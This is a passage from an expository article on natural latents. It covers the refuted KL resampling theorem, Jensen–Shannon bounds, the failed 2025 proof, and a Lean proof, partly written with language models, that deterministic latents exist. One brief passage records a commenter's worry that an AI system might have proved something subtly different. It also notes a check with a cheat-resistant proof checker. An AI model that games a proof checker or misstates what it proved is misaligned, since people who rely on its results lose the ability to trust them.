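The theorem therefore assumes latents that are good in KL divergence but guarantees only that the resulting latents are good in JS divergence. This is a loss for the theory of natural latents. The translation result, for example, bounds one agent's uncertainty about another's latent using mutual information and entropy, and a small JS error doesn't by itself make those quantities small.

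Some commenters on Lorell's post defended KL divergence on principle. One argued that its asymmetry is deliberate, because KL measures the penalty for modelling a true distribution with a false one. This commenter thought anyone who wishes it were symmetric is probably using the wrong tool, but took no position on whether the theorem needed KL. Another replied that KL did seem principled here, since natural latents are supposed to be the variables minds converge on, and minds should prefer models with only a small penalty when they compress and predict. A third asked what "true" and "false" could mean when the probabilities are only someone's beliefs.

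The last question has a fairly good answer here. Once Γ has replaced Λ, Q is what the agent believes about Γ and the observables, and R is a simplified model that predicts Γ from X2 alone. D_KL(Q‖R) is the extra log loss the agent should expect from using the simplified model. Measuring the error with Jensen–Shannon divergence instead doesn't remove that loss, and in the erasure example the loss grows out of proportion to the old errors.

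JS divergence can be used to bound how many samples are needed to tell two distributions apart. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the divergence is d nats, ln(1/r)/d independent samples are enough for the best classifier to identify the source with an error rate of at most r. For the noisy copies, where ε1 is 0.035, 131 samples of X1, X2 and the latent are enough to tell P from Q with 99% accuracy. A small JS error means that detecting the failure of a condition may take a lot of data, but it doesn't limit how much harm the failure can do to someone who relies on the condition.

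Lorell liked the interpretation of JS divergence as information about a sample's source, but wrote that JS divergence "looks somewhat ad-hoc" beside KL divergence. He left open whether the rest of the theory should switch to it, and planned to look next for a principled way to choose an error measure for latents.

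## What the theorem was for: the existence of deterministic natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell wanted the resampling theorem as a step towards a larger claim: whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with errors at most a constant times larger. More precisely, they conjectured that there is a number n, the same for every distribution, such that if some latent Λ has all three KL errors at most ε, then some latent D satisfies

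H(D|X1) ≤ nε, H(D|X2) ≤ nε and I(X1;X2|D) ≤ nε.

One way to look for D is to remove the noise from Λ. If Λ is the bias of a die, for example, we could drop the finer digits that the rolls leave uncertain. Either batch of rolls then determines the remaining digits more reliably, but the two batches are no longer independent given those digits. The conjecture requires that, for every distribution, some compromise keeps both kinds of error small.

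D can also be unrelated to Λ's own values. In the noisy-copy example with 1% noise, Λ's stochastic errors total 0.083 nats. Judged as a deterministic latent, Λ has errors totalling 0.112 nats, because each observable leaves some doubt about it. Copying X1 does better, because the only error is H(X1|X2), which is 0.097 nats, or 1.18 times the stochastic total.

### Why the conjecture mattered

Wentworth and Lorell had written an earlier paper on translation between agents using stochastic latents. In the background note to *Natural Latents*, they called it mediocre and complained of an "ugly and confusing caveat on everything". Deterministic latents gave much cleaner guarantees, but they worried that such latents were too rare to cover real cases. The conjecture, if true, would remove that worry, since the existence of a stochastic latent would guarantee a deterministic one nearby.

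The conjecture also had a practical motivation. Stochastic latents are relatively easy to look for in data, as Wentworth and Lorell noted in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The three stochastic conditions together require each of X1, X2 and Λ to mediate between the other two, so one can search a dataset for triples of measured variables with this property. The conjecture would then guarantee an approximate deterministic constraint behind each triple.

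In April 2025, Lorell and Wentworth offered $500 for a proof. They would accept an n of 2 or 3 and reserved judgement on anything much larger. The bound had to hold for both large and small ε, and go to zero as ε did. They also said they might pay part of the money for a sufficiently damaging counterexample. Four months later, they found a proof themselves and closed the bounty.

### The proof of August 2025

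The proof begins by resampling Λ from X1, which makes redundancy through X1 exact. The KL resampling theorem implies that the new latent Γ has a redundancy error of at most 9ε through X2.

That theorem didn't mention mediation, but a change of viewpoint seemed to supply the missing bound. The resampled distribution is

P[X1] P[X2|X1] P[Λ|X1],

which is also what we get if we keep X1 and Λ and redraw X2 from X1. We can therefore treat X2 as the latent and X1 and Λ as its observables. The old mediation condition becomes a redundancy condition, and the same theorem gives a mediation error of at most 9ε.

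The next step replaces Γ with a Pareto-optimal latent whose three errors are each no larger than Γ's. A latent is Pareto-optimal if no other latent over the same observables reduces one error without increasing another. Redundancy through X1 remains exact because its error was zero under Γ and can't increase.

Suppose two values of this latent, λ and λ′, are both possible for the same value of X1. At an optimum, the derivatives of the errors have to balance. The KL errors are averages of logarithms, so the balance condition is a sum of logarithms. Subtracting the condition for λ′ from the condition for λ leaves one term that depends only on X1 and another that depends only on X2. Since every pair of values of X1 and X2 is assumed to have positive probability, the two terms add up to zero for every pair, so each must be constant. Therefore λ and λ′ give X2 exactly the same distribution, and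 we can merge them without increasing any error.

Once we have merged all such values, each value of X1 is compatible with only one value of the merged latent D. This makes D a function of X1, so H(D|X1) = 0 and the redundancy error I(D;X1|X2) equals H(D|X2), which is therefore at most 9ε. The mediation error is also at most 9ε, which would prove the conjecture with n = 9.

Wentworth and Lorell called the merging property a "big and very welcome surprise". In the discussion of the August proof, one of them explained that Pareto-optimal latents don't have this property in general. The property depends on one redundancy condition holding exactly, and they noticed it only after assuming that resampling guaranteed this condition. Both 9ε bounds come from the KL resampling theorem, so the proof failed when Gillen and Harwood refuted that theorem.

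### Why the Jensen–Shannon theorem does not restore it

Lorell's JS theorem can replace the first step of the proof, but the rest doesn't follow, because the theorem guarantees that Γ has small JS errors, while the optimisation starts from Γ's KL errors, which can be disproportionately large compared with Λ's. Doing the optimisation in JS divergence also fails, because JS divergence contains the logarithm of a midpoint between two distributions, and the logarithm of a sum doesn't separate into a term for X1 and a term for X2. The last step also needs KL divergence, because a small JS error doesn't bound H(D|X2).

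The conjecture can still hold where resampling fails. In the erasure example, Λ = X2 is already a good deterministic latent, since its only error, H(Λ|X1), equals the stochastic error e ln 2. Resampling from X1 makes this latent worse. Resampling from X2 would leave it unchanged, but that approach does not work in a two-way version of the example.

Let A and B be independent fair bits. X1 always contains B, and contains A unless an erasure removes it, which happens with probability e. X2 always contains A, and contains B unless a separate erasure removes it, also with probability e. The pair (A, B) is a good deterministic latent. It has no mediation error, and recovering it from either observable alone has an error of e ln 2.

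Suppose we insist on a function of X1 alone, as the August proof does. There are two cases:

- For both values of B, the function distinguishes A = 0 from A = 1. It must then treat an erased A differently from at least one of them, so someone who sees only X2 has at least h(e)/2 nats of uncertainty about it.
- For some value of B, the function doesn't distinguish A = 0 from A = 1. It then leaves a mediation error of at least (1−e)(ln 2)/2.

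For small e, both quantities exceed any fixed multiple of e ln 2, and by symmetry the same is true of functions of X2 alone. The August proof's conclusion is therefore false in KL divergence, and D must sometimes depend on both observables.

### Searching for a counterexample

When Gillen and Harwood reported the flaw, they still expected the conjecture to be true. Gillen wrote in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that in a week of partly manual searching, the best deterministic error had always been within a factor of 2 of the best stochastic error.

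Gillen and Harwood (2026) described their later work in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. They started from two latents that exist for every distribution. A constant's only error is its mediation error, I(X1;X2), and the only error of a copy of one observable is the uncertainty that the other leaves about it. There is therefore always a deterministic latent whose largest error is at most

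min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)].

They then took two fair bits that agree with some fixed probability and used numerical optimisation to find the best latents. When the bits agree less than 75% of the time, a constant is the best latent of either kind. Above that, the best stochastic latent is a coin flip when the bits disagree and is biased towards their shared value when they agree. The ratio of the lowest total error for a deterministic latent to the lowest for a stochastic one peaks at 1.818, when the bits agree about 89% of the time. At that point, a constant and a copy of one bit each have a total error of half a bit, while the best stochastic latent has about 0.275 bits.

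Gillen and Harwood regarded this as almost a proof for two fair bits. They showed that their stochastic latent was a local optimum, but not that it was the global one. Changing how often each bit is 1 didn't seem to raise the ratio. For observables with three values each, a long automated search found ratios of up to about 1.79, apart from a few larger ones caused by optimiser failures. These failures become much more common as the observables grow, so the searches provided little evidence about large systems. They also wrote that the conjecture seems to be true in JS divergence, and counted this in its favour.

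They tried to turn the numbers into a proof by showing that no stochastic latent can have an error much smaller than the minimum above, which would mean that a constant or a copy is always good enough. A commenter on their post gave a counterexample. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 2k random bits whose first k bits are the same and whose remaining bits are independent. The shared bits are a natural latent with zero error, but all three quantities in the minimum equal k bits. The example is consistent with the conjecture, because the shared bits are a deterministic latent, but proving the conjecture requires finding latents like this one, which keep part of an observable and discard the rest.

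Another attempt used the fact that one can often write a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. KL divergence is convex, so the redundancy error of a mixture is at most the average error of its components. A proof needs an inequality in the opposite direction, to rule out mixing making the error much smaller. The reverse inequalities that Gillen and Harwood found had an additive constant, which made them useless as the stochastic error approached zero. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two.

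### The machine-checked proof

It took seven months. On 11 August 2026, Lorell posted a proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step of a mathematical argument. He had spent about a month experimenting with ways of using language models to write formal proofs. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a function D of the observables such that, for every latent Λ,

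I(X1;X2|D) + H(D|X1) + H(D|X2) ≤ C [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)],

with C = 1771. The same D works against every Λ, and C doesn't depend on the size of the observables.

This also settles the original conjecture. If each of Λ's errors is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so each of D's errors is at most 3Cε. With C = 1771, this gives n = 5313, far larger than the 2 or 3 in the bounty. A constant latent already has a total error of I(X1;X2), the mutual information between the observables, so the theorem's bound improves on it only if Λ's total error is less than 1/1771 of that.

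Other contributors soon reduced C, again with the help of language models. One used Anthropic's Claude Fable to reach 698, and a later proof lowered it to 96, the lowest value announced in the discussion of Lorell's post. Even 96 is too large to give a useful bound for the noisy copies with 1% noise, because it only limits D's total error to 7.9 nats, while copying X1 gives an error of 0.097 nats.

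Lorell expected the true constant to be about 2, since 1.838 kept appearing in his tests. Another contributor then showed that C must be at least 1.948, which is higher than any ratio found in the earlier searches. The best possible constant is therefore between 1.948 and 96. Lorell hopes for a value between 2 and 5, and for a simpler proof that also constructs D. He argued that a nearly tight bound would probably reveal more about the problem, because the proof of a loose one can rely on steps that have little to do with the problem's structure.

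Lean's kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. One commenter worried that an AI system might have proved something subtly different. Another, who had formalised the conjecture by hand before Lorell's post appeared, derived that version from Lorell's files with a little connecting code and also ran the result through a checker designed to resist deliberate cheating. The result is considerably more reliable than the KL resampling theorem, which its authors and several readers had believed.

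It improves our understanding much less. Lorell chose not to write the proof out in prose, joking that it was unfit "for even impolite human company", and said he hadn't gone over its internals very carefully. Nobody in the discussion has said whether the proof uses resampling. A description of the version with C = 698 mentions Hölder's inequality and maximal correlation (the highest correlation obtainable between a function of X1 and a function of X2). Neither is a form of resampling, but the description is too brief to rule resampling out.

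#### A stronger version that fails

One contributor disliked the sums in Lorell's inequality because they allow D to trade one kind of error for another. This contributor wanted D to mediate at least as well as Λ, with redundancy errors at most a constant multiple of Λ's. Claude Opus 5 produced a counterexample showing this is impossible.

Let X1 be a fair bit, and let X2 differ from it with probability q. Let Λ reveal X1 with probability t and be blank otherwise. Its mediation error is (1−t) I(X1;X2), and its redundancy errors total t h(q). A constant D has a slightly larger mediation error, I(X1;X2), so it does not qualify. Every other function D of the two bits has H(D|X1) + H(D|X2) of at least h(q), which is 1/t times Λ's total redundancy error. Since t can be arbitrarily small, this ratio has no upper bound.

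The example works because a stochastic latent, unlike a deterministic one, can be informative only some of the time. It also depends on allowing no increase in the mediation error. If we allow D a fixed extra amount of that error, a constant qualifies once t is small enough, and the ratio stays bounded. The contributor accepted the counterexample and began work on a weaker version.

Extending Lorell's theorem to more observables was more successful. A contributor used GPT-5.6 to obtain Lean proofs for any finite number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. The proofs cover the strong form of redundancy, in which each observable alone is enough to recover the latent, and weaker forms in which recovering it takes several observables together, up to all but one.

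### Its place in the natural abstraction programme

The theorem provides a translation guarantee for someone who starts with a stochastic latent. Suppose Alice's latent has stochastic errors totalling s, and Bob uses any latent Λ′ with mediation error m. Combining Lorell's inequality with the earlier translation bound gives H(D|Λ′) ≤ m + Cs. If m and Cs are small, Bob's latent nearly determines D, though not necessarily Alice's original latent.

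The proofs in *Natural Latents* assume a deterministic latent, so they never depended on the conjecture. Wentworth and Lorell needed the conjecture to claim that this assumption loses little generality, and they had to withdraw that claim when the August proof failed. Lorell's proof restores the claim for latents with very small errors, but it doesn't show that such latents are common.

Opinions differ on how much this result matters. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell expected it to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents". One reader, who had begun to fear that the research was only strengthening its foundations, welcomed the result as a sign that deeper progress was possible. A year later, a contributor who had spent many tokens on improving the bounds called the problem a fun challenge but not particularly important to the wider programme. The contributor's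 view seems more accurate for now. The theorem makes deterministic latents a safer choice of definition, but with a constant of 96 and no method for constructing D, it offers little help in finding a concept inside an AI system.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who shared the programme's hopes, had already criticised its mathematics in 2023, writing that he found Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". He had studied an earlier theorem about the information that survives when one repeatedly resamples a system's variables. The theorem required infinitely many variables, and Soares could find no version that behaved well for a finite number. He objected that a theory of how people form the concept of a window can't rely on such a theorem, because "There are only finitely many windows!" He also thought Wentworth tended to draw wrong conclusions from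 shoddy technical work and then build on them.

The first objection doesn't apply to Lorell's theorem, which concerns finite observables and has an explicit error bound. The events of August 2025 lend some support to the second objection. Wentworth and Lorell published the larger proof a day after the resampling theorem it relied on, and had dismissed numerical counterexamples as rounding error. They also investigated the reported flaw publicly as soon as they learned of it, and conceded it.

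Natural latents are now part of a more general theory, Sam Eisenstat's condensation, which replaces the single latent with a collection, one for each set of observables, though many of them may be empty. In data that form clusters within larger groups, for example, one latent might describe the centre of a cluster and another the centre of a group. To score a collection, one adds up the conditional entropies of all the latents that contribute to each set of observables and compares the total with the entropy of that set. The total can't be lower than that entropy, and the collection is a perfect condensation if the two are equal for every set. Two perfect condensations of the same observables must agree, in the sense that each latent in one is a function of the corresponding latent in the other together with the latents above it.

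In March 2026, researchers at a residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad showed that a natural latent gives a condensation with at most twice the error. The condensation has the natural latent at the top, the individual observables at the bottom, and nothing in between. In the exact case, the theorem that two natural latents determine each other then follows from Eisenstat's agreement theorem. In the other direction, an approximate condensation yields a natural latent over any set of observables, although recovering it generally requires all but one of them. A single observable is enough only if the set has almost no structure at lower levels, such as clusters within a group. Building a condensation from a natural latent requires a deterministic latent, so a researcher who has only a stochastic one must first apply Lorell's theorem, which introduces the constant C into the error bound.
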